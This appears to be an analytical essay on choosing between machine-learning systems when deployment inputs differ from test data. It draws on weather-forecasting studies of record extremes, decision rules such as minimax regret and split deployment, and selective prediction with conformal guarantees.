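The result may not extend to general-purpose models. When the researchers tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, the correlation on the selected chest X-rays was 0.94. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models had no special training on images from the familiar hospitals, so both sets of images may have been new to them. Alternatively, they may have trained on both sets, since many of the datasets are public.

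I find the study convincing on a narrower point than its largest number suggests.

A model can have a better average score than another model on new data but do worse on a large part of that data, and the average alone doesn't reveal this.

### When a shift changes the ranking

Moving from familiar data to deployment data can raise every model's error rate and still leave the best model in first place. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, point out that someone choosing between models is misled only when the order changes. They trained sets of 48 small neural networks on problems from biology and compared how the networks in each set ranked on familiar data and on deployment data. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the ranking on familiar data was useless for predicting the ranking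 on deployment data.

For predicting the properties of molecules, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, even in a test built to have a mismatch. It was only 0.19 for predicting responses to drugs absent from training, and 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks. In the task with the negative correlation, every protein variant in deployment was fitter than the fittest one in training, so the networks had to extrapolate. The network that did best on this task was four times as wide as the one that did best on familiar data. Choosing by the familiar test gave a mean squared error of 22.9, compared with 20.6 for the best network available.

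The researchers hoped that measurements of the trained network could replace the familiar test when the test's ranking failed. These measurements did not consistently help, and adding one of them to the test score made the choice significantly worse on the task with the negative correlation. The study covers only small networks and biological data, but it suggests that there may be no easy substitute for testing on the new kind of input.

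When two systems are tied, there is no ranking to preserve, so any shift in the inputs that affects them unequally will make one better than the other, as it does with A and B.

### Weather forecasts on record-breaking days

Weather forecasting is a useful test case because forecasts can be checked within days, and decades of measurements show which conditions are new. Physics-based models use equations of motion to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather over recent decades.

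Studies of single events had given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues note in slides from May 2026 that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than a leading physics-based model on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) therefore covered every record in a whole year. It compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

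The study divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells. A heat record was a temperature higher than any in the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the AI models' training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell had two temperature readings a day, so heat records made up less than 0.1% of all temperature readings and had almost no effect on average scores.

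Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the moment it is for), and all three AI models forecast wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results were similar for 2018, and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that the researchers tested against the same reference data as HRES.

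The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A model with a hard cap at the old record would be at least 1 °C too low when the temperature exceeded the record by 1 °C, and at least 5 °C too low when it exceeded the record by 5 °C. HRES had much less of this bias.

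The AI models also tended to forecast records for the same places and times as each other. The researchers conclude that the models make errors on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. This would limit the value of using one model to check another. However, accurate models would also agree about when to forecast a record, so the agreement doesn't show how much of their error is shared.

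Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well, and suggest that a model may cope with a new event if it resembles past extremes in other regions. Another AI model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones better when its training data included such storms.

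### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose the old record is 39 °C and, on certain days, highs of 36 °C and 40 °C are equally likely. One forecaster predicts the average, 38 °C, and another always predicts 40 °C. On the days that reach 40 °C, the second forecaster is right and the first is 2 °C too low. Over all these days, though, the first has a mean squared error of 4 and the second has 8. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster who expects to be judged only on extreme days has a reason to exaggerate.

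Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said that error on record days should not be the only measure. They also reported errors on all weather, which did not suggest that HRES exaggerates. They measured precision, the share of forecast records that really occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Together these account for both false alarms and misses, and HRES did better on them for heat, cold and wind. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on the cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better again, although there were far fewer of these cases.

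A related objection is that the AI models and HRES produce different kinds of forecast. These AI models are deterministic, so they give a single value, and training them to minimise squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES also gives a single value, but it simulates one way the weather could develop, so its forecast can be as extreme as real weather. Wessel and colleagues found that this difference matters even without AI. They compared HRES with the average of the same centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes. On heat records in 2022, HRES was above that average more than 80% of the time, so it had a much smaller error on record days.

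The soft cap has a similar alternative explanation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average would be too low on days that turned out to be extreme, and the error would grow as the days got more extreme. A bias that grows this way is therefore weak evidence that the AI models cannot extrapolate.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the difference between the two kinds of forecast. For each model and place, they turned every forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what happened after higher and lower forecasts. If 40 °C often follows a forecast of 38 °C, the converted forecast gives 40 °C a high probability. They then scored these probabilities on all days, emphasizing values beyond the record. GraphCast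 beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time they considered.

This method measures how much information a forecast contains, which may be more than a user can get out of it. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same year they tested it on. When they fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020, the scores were worse, generally by more at more extreme thresholds.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how HRES and three AI models forecast record-breaking weather in 2022, using the same starting data and the same events. HRES tended to do best when only record-breaking days were scored, while the AI models generally did better when other days were included. The AI models' errors were mostly misses, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. One of the scores penalises a false alarm three times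 as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours a model that rarely predicts records. Choosing a score therefore involved judging which error is worse, and someone who issues heat warnings might judge differently.

### Newer models

In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) reports that the climate scientist Leonardo Olivetti considers the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study part of an "older generation". Newer models produce ensembles, which researchers can compare directly with physics-based ensembles.

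For heat, these comparisons favour AI. Wessel and colleagues counted how many of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. The share was 39–45% for the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for a version of GenCast, another AI model. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the AI models still did clearly better on scores that also count false alarms.

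Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, with thresholds set at increasing margins beyond the old record. The AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast too many large records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin and lead time increased.

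The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One had 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models were clearly ahead on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. They also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though every ensemble missed more records than it did with the reconstructions. About 51% of station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with about 62% for the physics-based one.

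*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, November 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, reaches a less favourable conclusion about AI. It separates extremes within the range of the training data from records beyond it, a division much like the one between familiar-but-hard and novel inputs. Within the range, AI models were mostly better at forecasting temperature and the paths of tropical cyclones, but often underestimated the cyclones' intensity. Beyond it, physics-based models kept their advantage. The review excluded preprints, so it does not cover the recent comparisons of ensembles, which are better evidence about how current models handle heat records.

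A forecaster with the newer AI ensembles may no longer have to choose between better average accuracy and better forecasts of record heat. Wessel and colleagues note that their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation, but any such problems don't currently make the AI forecasts of heat records worse than the physics-based ones. It is less clear whether the same is true of rainfall. Zhang and colleagues left it out because the reference data are unreliable, and Messori and colleagues found mixed evidence on extreme rain even within the range of past weather.

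### Running both kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel. In a press release from Zhang's university, KIT, titled *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang says that for high-risk applications "one should not rely solely on AI". The newer results weaken the original argument for this advice, at least for heat, but there are other reasons to follow it.

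The two kinds of model still make different errors. When Biegert and colleagues compared them on the same records, the AI models mostly missed records and HRES mostly raised false alarms, so a forecaster who sees both has some warning that one may be wrong. Messori and colleagues also found that hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with physics-based forecasts, gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements. Most AI weather models still need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can forecast, so a weather service that shut down its physics-based system entirely would also lose the starting data for most of its AI forecasts.

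## Decision rules when the mix of inputs in use is unknown

System A is better than System B when more than 2% of inputs are novel, and B is better when fewer are. A buyer often has to choose before anyone can measure the share of novel inputs, w. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, an unknown fact like w is called the *state of the world*. The buyer lists every state that seems possible, works out how each system would perform in each one, and applies a rule to those results to choose one.

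Suppose the buyer knows that 8% of inputs will be hard and thinks w could be anything from 0 to 3%. A's average risk is then between 0.89% and 1.04%, and B's is between 0.29% and 1.34%.

### Dominance

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. Nearly all decision theorists agree that nobody should knowingly choose a dominated option. If the buyer could rule out values of w above 1.5%, B would dominate A.

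With a range of 0 to 3%, neither system dominates the other, which is the usual situation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". The buyer can still look for a reasonable rule, but people can reasonably disagree about which to use.

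### Expected loss, minimax loss and minimax regret

A buyer who can say how likely each value of w is has a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible states. The usual rule is then to minimise *expected loss*:

choose the c with the lowest average of L(c, w), weighting each w by its probability

If the share of novel inputs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3%, A's expected error rate is 0.97% and B's is 0.82%, so the buyer chooses B. Both error rates change linearly with the novel share, so the choice depends only on the average novel share under the buyer's prior. The buyer chooses B if that average is below 2% and A if it is above 2%.

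The statistician Abraham Wald studied what to do without a prior. His *minimax loss* rule, from the 1940s, protects against the worst state:

choose the c with the lowest value of [the largest L(c, w) over all possible w]

Economists usually measure welfare instead of loss, and call the same rule *maximin* because it maximises the minimum welfare. Both systems do worst at w = 3%, where A errs on 1.04% of inputs and B on 1.34%, so the buyer chooses A.

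Another statistician, Leonard Savage, suggested a different rule in a 1951 review of Wald's book. *Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available in the same state. The *minimax regret* rule is:

choose the c with the lowest value of [the largest L(c, w) − L(best option at w, w) over all possible w]

A's regret is largest at w = 0, where its error rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than B's. B's regret is largest at w = 3%, where its error rate is 0.3 points higher than A's. The buyer chooses B because its largest regret is smaller.

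| | System A | System B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, all w from 0 to 3% equally likely | 0.97% | 0.82% | B |
| Largest loss | 1.04% | 1.34% | A |
| Largest regret, in percentage points | 0.6 | 0.3 | B |

Minimax loss leads to a different choice because it compares the systems only at w = 3%. It leaves out the case with no novel inputs, where A makes 89 errors per 10,000 and B makes 29.

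Minimax loss can also depend too much on situations where every option does badly. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example in which the task is to estimate an average and the loss is the squared error. In one possible distribution every value is 0.1, and in the other the values are 0 and 1 with equal probability. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. Even a perfect estimate would have a loss of 0.25 in the second distribution, so both options have their largest loss there. The minimax loss rule leads to 0.6, whose largest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But in the first distribution the estimate of 0.6 has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.04 for 0.3, which gives it a maximum regret of 0.21. The estimate of 0.3 has a maximum regret of only 0.03.

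Scans that don't settle the diagnosis have a similar effect. If one possible mix contains many of them, every system will have a high error rate on it, and a buyer who follows minimax loss may choose mainly by small differences on that mix. If the buyer uses regret instead, the errors that all the systems share cancel out.

### Partly known probabilities

Many buyers know something about the probabilities but not enough to state a single prior. They can work with a set of priors, which statisticians call Γ (gamma). *Γ-minimax* means choosing the option whose highest expected loss across these priors is lowest, and *Γ-minimax regret* does the same with expected regret. When outcomes are measured as welfare instead of loss, the first rule is called *Γ-maximin* and the second keeps its name. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls these rules hybrids because they average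 over states but also guard against a bad prior.

Suppose w will be 3% if a hospital replaces its scanner and 0 if it does not, and the managers put the chance of replacement between 50% and 80%. For expected loss, the least favourable prior for both systems is an 80% chance of replacement, which gives an expected error rate of 1.01% for A and 1.13% for B. A is therefore the Γ-minimax choice. For regret, the least favourable prior differs between the systems. A's expected regret is highest at a 50% chance, where it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 percentage points. B's is highest at an 80% chance, where it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 percentage points. B is therefore the Γ-minimax regret choice.

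If the managers could narrow the chance to between 50% and 60%, both rules would lead to B. If they could not narrow it at all, the rules would become ordinary minimax loss and minimax regret.

### Mixes close to the test mix

Machine-learning researchers often apply minimax loss to all the distributions within some distance of the one they have data on. This is *distributionally robust* choice:

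choose the c with the lowest value of [the largest average risk over all distributions within distance r of the test distribution]

Researchers mostly use the minimax idea to train models. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Zhang, 2019) applies it to a problem closer to the buyer's, choosing from a fixed list of options when several input distributions are plausible. One of the paper's cases was a large hospital in China that had to schedule operations. No surgeon there had performed more than 138 operations of any one type in 2014, and statistical tests could not settle which of two standard distributions described how long the operations took. The schedule with the lowest worst-case average cost had significantly lower operating costs than schedules from other widely used methods.

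Suppose r is 1% for A and B, so up to 1% of all inputs may move from any region to any other. By the limit that Kim and colleagues prove, the error rate can then rise to 1.09% for A and 1.34% for B, so the buyer chooses A. When two systems tie on the test, a small shift of this kind always favours the system with the smaller gap between its best and worst regions.

Minimax regret gives a tie over the same set of mixes. B leads by 0.375 points if 1% of inputs move from novel to hard, and A leads by the same amount if they move the other way. B did better under minimax regret in the earlier example because the range from 0 to 3% extends two points below the break-even share of 2% and only one point above it.

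### How the range affects the choice

If w could be as high as 10%, all three main rules favor A. Its largest loss is 1.38%, compared with 3.78% for B. Its largest regret is still 0.6 points, while B's rises to 2.4. If all values of w in this range are equally likely, the expected error rate is 1.14% for A and 2.04% for B.

| Highest w considered possible | Expected loss, all w equally likely | Minimax loss | Minimax regret |
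|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | B | B | B |
| 3% | B | A | B |
| 5% | A | A | A |
| 10% | A | A | A |

When the range starts at zero, the choice under minimax loss changes from B to A once the upper limit passes 2%. Under the other two rules, it changes at 4%, because the systems' error rates are linear in w and so both rules depend only on whether the midpoint of the range is above 2%.

Two buyers who use different rules but the same upper limit will therefore disagree only if that limit is between 2% and 4%. Buyers who use the same rule can also disagree if their limits fall on opposite sides of the point where the rule switches from one system to the other. For this pair of systems, asking the people who know which scanners are on order may be more useful than debating which rule to use.

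### Splitting the deployment

The buyer can split the inputs between systems. Manski (2009) introduces this idea in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, it is certain to save half.

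To apply this to A and B, send a randomly chosen share d of inputs to B and the rest to A. If w turns out to be 0, B was the better system, and the buyer regrets the inputs that went to A. The regret is 0.6 × (1 − d) points. If w turns out to be 3%, A was better and the regret is 0.3 × d points. For values of w in between, the regret is smaller than at one of these ends. Raising d lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal:

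0.6 × (1 − d) = 0.3 × d, which gives d = 2/3

The buyer sends two thirds of inputs to B and one third to A. The maximum regret is then 0.2 points, compared with 0.3 for B alone and 0.6 for A alone.

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general result for two options. Let M_A be the largest amount by which A can be better than B, and M_B the largest amount by which B can be better than A. Then:

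share sent to B = M_B / (M_A + M_B)

maximum regret = M_A × M_B / (M_A + M_B)

If each option is better in some possible state, minimax regret always splits the inputs between them, and the maximum regret is always lower than with either option alone. When w can be as high as 10%, the formula assigns 20% of inputs to B, and the maximum regret is 0.48 points instead of 0.6.

The other rules give no reason to split here. Under minimax loss, A is better at w = 3%, where both systems do worst, so sending any inputs to B raises the largest loss. It is 1.24% for the split, compared with 1.04% for A alone. Under expected loss, the system with the lower expected error rate should get every input, unless the two tie. This would change if harm grew faster than the number of errors, for example because a clinic could cope with a few errors a week but not with many. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for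 Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares that case to an investor who dislikes risk and spreads money over several assets.

The calculation also needs the assignment to be random, so that both systems face the same value of w.

### What a split teaches and what it costs

Manski's second argument for splitting is that it works as an experiment. In his example, a school district knows that its pupils complete an average of 2.7 out of 4 years of high school. It is considering a new summer programme, but doesn't know its effect, so the average with the programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4 years. Under the minimax regret rule, the district gives the programme to (4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0), or 32.5%, of pupils. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first year. The average with the programme must now lie between 0.9 and 3.9 years, so the share of pupils given the programme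 rises to 40%. As more results come in, the share rises to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100%, when the district learns that the average with the programme is 3.1 years. Manski calls this *adaptive diversification*. The district never treats one year's pupils worse than it would under the rule in order to learn something for later ones.

The argument is weaker for A and B because the main unknown is the mix of inputs, which the buyer can learn by counting inputs as they arrive, whichever system handles them. If the count shows that w is between 1% and 3%, the rule changes to an even split. If it shows that w is below 2%, all inputs go to B.

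Splitting the inputs between the two systems does help if the buyer can't tell which inputs are novel. The difference between their error rates in use then shows which is better on the current mix, as long as someone later finds out the right answers. The comparison can take a while because it needs many inputs. At w = 0, 10,000 inputs for each system would probably be enough, since we would expect 89 errors from one and 29 from the other. At w = 3%, the gap is half as large and both systems make more errors, so the buyer might need several times as many inputs.

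Splitting inputs between the two systems means the buyer has to pay for two contracts, connect two products to its records and train staff on both. Compared with using B alone, it lowers the maximum regret by 0.1 points, or 10 errors per 10,000 inputs. That reduction might justify the extra expense and work for a national screening programme but not for a small clinic.

Sometimes splitting is impossible. Manski's example is climate policy, because everyone shares the same atmosphere even though governments can regulate emitters differently. Similarly, a weather service can't sensibly give half of a town one public heat warning and the other half a different one.

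### Whether splitting is fair

Under a split, two patients with the same kind of scan can get different treatment. If both scans are novel, the one sent to A has a 5% chance of an error and the one sent to B has a 35% chance. Manski distinguishes equal treatment before assignment from equal treatment after it. A split provides only the first, because both patients have the same chance of getting each system but can be assigned to different ones.

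Democratic societies usually want equality in the second sense. For example, people with the same income and deductions owe the same tax. But Manski points out that these societies also accept random tax audits, jury service and lotteries for residence permits. Medical ethics allows randomised trials when doctors don't know which treatment is better, which is close to the position of a buyer who doesn't know w.

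The comparison with trials holds only while the hospital can't tell the patients apart. If staff can see that a scan came from a new scanner, they have a good reason to send it to A, and choosing at random would be hard to defend. Sorting is also more accurate. If the hospital could send every novel scan to A and the rest to B, the error rate at w = 3% would be 0.44%, and this arrangement would dominate A, B and every random split.

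Even imperfect sorting could help. The best novelty detector in Pasarkar and Dieng's tests missed 39% of novel images on average and wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones. A hospital that sent flagged scans to A and the rest to B would have an error rate of about 0.82% at w = 3%, lower than either system's alone. This assumes that the false alarms fall evenly on routine and hard scans, and that B does no worse than usual on the novel scans the detector misses. If most of the false alarms were hard scans, many hard scans would go to A, which is worse at reading them.

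### Evaluating algorithms on every possible population

The same rules can apply earlier, when developers evaluate the methods that produce these systems. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that machine-learning researchers should replace their usual out-of-sample (OOS) tests with this approach. Researchers typically test a method on data they have held back, or enter a competition that scores everyone on the same hidden data. Both give a score on one set of test data after training on one sample. Dominitz and Manski would instead evaluate a method's performance over all the training samples it might have received, all the populations those samples might have come from, and all the populations on which someone might use it. They would then compare methods by a rule such as minimax regret.

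Their work on missing data shows how to estimate B's error rate when some kinds of input are untested. Suppose a vendor has tested B only on familiar inputs, and 2% of inputs in use will be novel. B's errors on familiar inputs amount to 0.29% of all inputs. B might get every novel input right or every one wrong, so its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.29% to 2.29%. The minimax regret estimate is the midpoint, 1.29%, which can't be wrong by more than 1 percentage point. Many analysts would instead assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones and report about 0.3%, which could be too low by almost 2 points.

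Those figures treat the familiar error rate as known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from K tested inputs that represent a share P of the population, the midpoint's maximum regret, measured in squared error, is:

¼ × [P²/K + (1 − P)²]

More tests of the same kind shrink only the first term. With P = 98% and K = 9,800, the maximum regret is about 0.000125. A hundred times as many tests would reduce it to about 0.0001, which corresponds to an error of 1 percentage point, and further tests on familiar inputs would not reduce it below that.

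Dominitz and Manski go further and say that measuring performance across all possible populations removes any need for test samples. That may be true for someone who knows how a method turns data into predictions and can calculate the results, though they acknowledge that the calculations can be very demanding because exact solutions exist only in certain cases. A hospital buying a finished product from a vendor that keeps its methods secret still needs tests to find the error rates for each region, and the decision rules help it use those rates.

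### Is minimax loss too pessimistic?

Savage called minimax "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. For example, a buyer choosing between A and B might first examine 500 inputs from real use and find that none are novel. If w were 3%, the chance of this would be about one in four million. But a buyer who follows minimax loss strictly will still choose A, because the rule compares plans only by their expected loss at w = 3%, and any plan that sometimes leads to B has a slightly higher expected loss there than always choosing A.

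Minimax regret does use the evidence. Dominitz and Manski explain in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2026) that when a choice depends on a sample, its regret is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the harm a wrong choice does. Suppose the buyer plans to choose B if fewer than 10 of the 500 inputs are novel, and A otherwise. A wrong choice is likely only when w is near 2%, where it does little harm. The maximum regret of this plan is less than 0.04 points, compared with 0.2 for the best split without a sample.

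Minimax loss still makes sense for a buyer with a firm limit. For example, a hospital might have only enough staff to catch and correct 110 errors per 10,000 scans, so any further errors would reach patients. A stays within that limit for every w up to 3%, while B exceeds it once w passes 2.3%.

A buyer can also make the rule less pessimistic by using what it knows to exclude some of the mixes. The training method in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) similarly uses prior knowledge about the target distribution to make the model less conservative. Fan and colleagues recommend looking at both the worst case and the average over the plausible distributions, and don't claim that worst-case analysis is better. Looking at both is easy when there are only two systems to compare.

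### Irrelevant alternatives

Under minimax regret, but not under the other two main rules, adding an option that the buyer doesn't choose can change which of the others the buyer chooses. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and thought it very serious.

Suppose w can be as high as 3.8%. A's maximum regret is 0.6 points and B's is 0.54, so a buyer who wants a single system chooses B. A third vendor then offers a system that errs on 0.1% of routine inputs, 10.5% of hard ones and 1% of novel ones. At w = 3.8%, this system is better than both A and B, which raises B's maximum regret to 0.65 points. A's is still 0.6 and the new system's is 0.64, so the buyer switches from B to A, even though the only change is the addition of a system it doesn't choose.

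Agarwal and Zhang, who recommend minimax regret for training models, give an example where its choice looks like a mistake. One model has losses of 0.50 on one distribution and 0.9 on another, and a second model has losses of 0.51 and 0.4. The second seems clearly preferable, since its loss is almost as low on the first distribution and far lower on the other. Minimax regret selects the second model when these are the only two options, but it selects the first if a third model with losses of 0 and 1 is added.

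The economist Amartya Sen replied to this type of objection in 1993, arguing that consistency axioms can't settle such questions without the context of the decision. Manski argues that breaking the axiom matters only if it makes someone worse off, and notes that when minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated. This is a fair defence for a hospital making its own choice but less convincing for a public tender, where a losing bid could decide which of the other bidders wins, and a vendor might submit a second product for that purpose. Before calculating regret, an agency that uses minimax regret should at least remove any system it would never deploy.

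### Arbitrary priors

Expected loss avoids that problem but requires a prior, and the buyer may have no good basis for choosing one. Manski observes that statisticians have proposed various default priors for people who don't have their own, but haven't agreed on which to use. Treating every value as equally likely isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the buyer describes the unknown.

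Suppose that w is between 1% and 4%. A buyer who treats all values in this range as equally likely gets an average of 2.5% and chooses A. Another buyer with the same information might instead consider the number of inputs per novel input, which is between 25 and 100. If this buyer treats all of those values as equally likely, the average w is about 1.85% and the buyer chooses B.

For A and B, at least, the buyer doesn't need a full prior. Only the average matters, so the buyer only needs to judge whether the expected share of novel inputs is above or below 2%. People who couldn't draw a probability curve may still be able to make that judgment with some confidence. If they can't, they could use a set of priors, as the hospital managers did, or minimax regret.

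### Deciding which mixes are possible

Each of these rules needs a list of possible states, which someone has to choose. In Manski (2026), *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the list is subjective but not arbitrary, because it should come from combining the available data with credible theory. A hospital could use its past records of unusual scans, the equipment it has on order and the experience of similar hospitals. Fan and colleagues treat their list of distributions as given, but suggest using statistical tests to drop those that new data contradict.

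Maximum regret can depend heavily on what is assumed to be possible. Dominitz and Manski (2026) calculated the maximum regret of choosing medical treatments with simplified prediction models. Most of these models did badly when the true risk of illness could vary in any way with a patient's characteristics. When the researchers assumed that the risk never falls as a certain characteristic increases, the maximum regret was often close to zero, provided that the threshold for treatment was well chosen. A doctor who knows that this assumption holds can safely use a simpler model, but one who is only guessing may choose badly, and the calculation won't show it.

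The list should also cover unknowns other than w. B's error rate of 35% was measured on the novel inputs in the test, and the novel inputs in use may be of other kinds. With w between 0 and 3%, the minimax regret choice would change from B to A if B's error rate on novel inputs were above 45%. A test with only 20 novel inputs could not rule out a rate that high.

Any list of states will be incomplete. Manski notes that decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and does not attempt to handle possibilities nobody has thought of. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, but not for a power cut that put out so many at once, and no decision rule applied to its original list would have accounted for that. A buyer can instead work backwards from the choice. For A and B under minimax regret, this means asking what would have to happen for w to exceed 4%, and whether anyone who knows the site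 finds that hard to imagine.

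## What the location of failures changes besides the average

If exactly 2% of inputs are novel, A and B make the same number of errors. But which inputs a system fails on affects whether it can hand a case over in time, how much harm each error does, whether many copies fail together, and whether a supervisor would think to check.

### The argument for each system

The argument for System A has four premises:

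1. Failures on familiar inputs show up in testing, because the test contains many such inputs.
2. A deployer who knows about these failures can budget for them, send the inputs to a person or have the vendor repair the system.
3. Failures on novel inputs go largely unmeasured.
4. The share of novel inputs can rise without warning.

The argument for System B has three:

1. Failures on familiar inputs do harm every day.
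2. Novel inputs are rare.
3. A deployer can detect some novel inputs, or keep them away from the system.

Tests measure error rates better on familiar inputs than on novel ones. In a test of 1,000 inputs, we would expect A to make 8 errors on 80 hard inputs and B to make 7 on 20 novel ones. Those results would be consistent with true error rates of about 4% to 19% for A on hard inputs and about 15% to 59% for B on novel ones. For kinds of novel input missing from the test, the deployer has no estimate.

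Knowing about a failure doesn't guarantee a remedy. If a scan leaves the diagnosis open, a radiologist who sees only that scan may do no better than A.

B's advantage on ordinary days can be large. Suppose no inputs are novel on four days out of five and 10% are novel on the fifth, so the average share of novel inputs is still 2%. Per 10,000 inputs, A makes 89 errors on an ordinary day and B makes 29. On the fifth day, A makes 138 and B makes 378. The two systems have the same average error rate over the five days.

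### When a system can hand over a case

In *selective prediction*, a system answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, usually by passing the case to a person. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out the best rule in 1970. The system should abstain when

probability of an error × harm of an error > cost of handing over

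Suppose a radiologist always reads scans correctly and each reading costs 8% as much as an error. System A should hand the radiologist its hard inputs, where it errs 10% of the time, and answer the novel ones, where it errs 5% of the time. System B should do the reverse.

| Per 10,000 inputs, on the test mix | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs handed over | 800 | 200 |
| Errors that remain | 19 | 29 |
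| Total cost, measured in errors | 83 | 45 |

B is now well ahead, because the radiologist prevents one error for every three of B's scans, compared with one for every ten of A's. The share of novel inputs at which A overtakes B rises from 2% to about 15%.

This assumes that each system recognises every input it should hand over. If A does this but B recognises only some novel inputs, B still performs better than A on the test mix as long as it recognises at least about 30% of them. When 10% of inputs are novel, B has to recognise about 95% of them to perform better than A.

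On familiar inputs, a system's confidence is often a good guide to when it should abstain. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it got 7.1% of the test images wrong. Gogulapati then used 1,000 other labelled images to choose a confidence threshold that accepted as many images as possible while keeping a cautious statistical estimate of the error rate on accepted images below 5%. With the best single measure of confidence, the network classified 84.8% of test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. Abstaining on the other 15% avoided about three-quarters of its errors.

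Adding a measure of how far each image lay from correctly classified examples made the results worse. With only 250 labelled images, the combined measure couldn't meet the 5% target. The study covers one network and no shifted images, but it supports the premise that a deployer can send many of A's failures to a person.

### A guarantee and its assumption

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, present a method that guarantees a limit on harm for any model. *Conformal* methods use labelled cases to set a system's decision rule, and their guarantees don't depend on the model being accurate. The simplest version works as follows:

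1. Collect n labelled cases and record the loss on each, from 0 to 1.
2. Give every case a risk score that estimates how bad the system's answer is likely to be.
3. For a new case, add up the losses on all labelled cases whose risk scores are no higher than its own.
4. Answer if (1 + that sum) / (n + 1) is at most α, the chosen limit, and otherwise abstain.

The 1 in the formula allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. The expected loss from answered cases, averaged over all cases, is then at most α. Poor risk scores can make the system abstain more often but don't break the guarantee. A second version limits the average loss per answered case.

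The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Novel inputs violate this assumption. Suppose a hospital calibrates B on 999 familiar scans and sets α to 1%. B errs on about three of them, so the formula cannot exceed (1 + 3) / 1,000, or 0.4%. B will therefore answer every scan, even a novel one with a higher risk score than any in the labelled set. If 10% of scans in use are novel, B errs on 3.8% of all scans, almost four times the limit.

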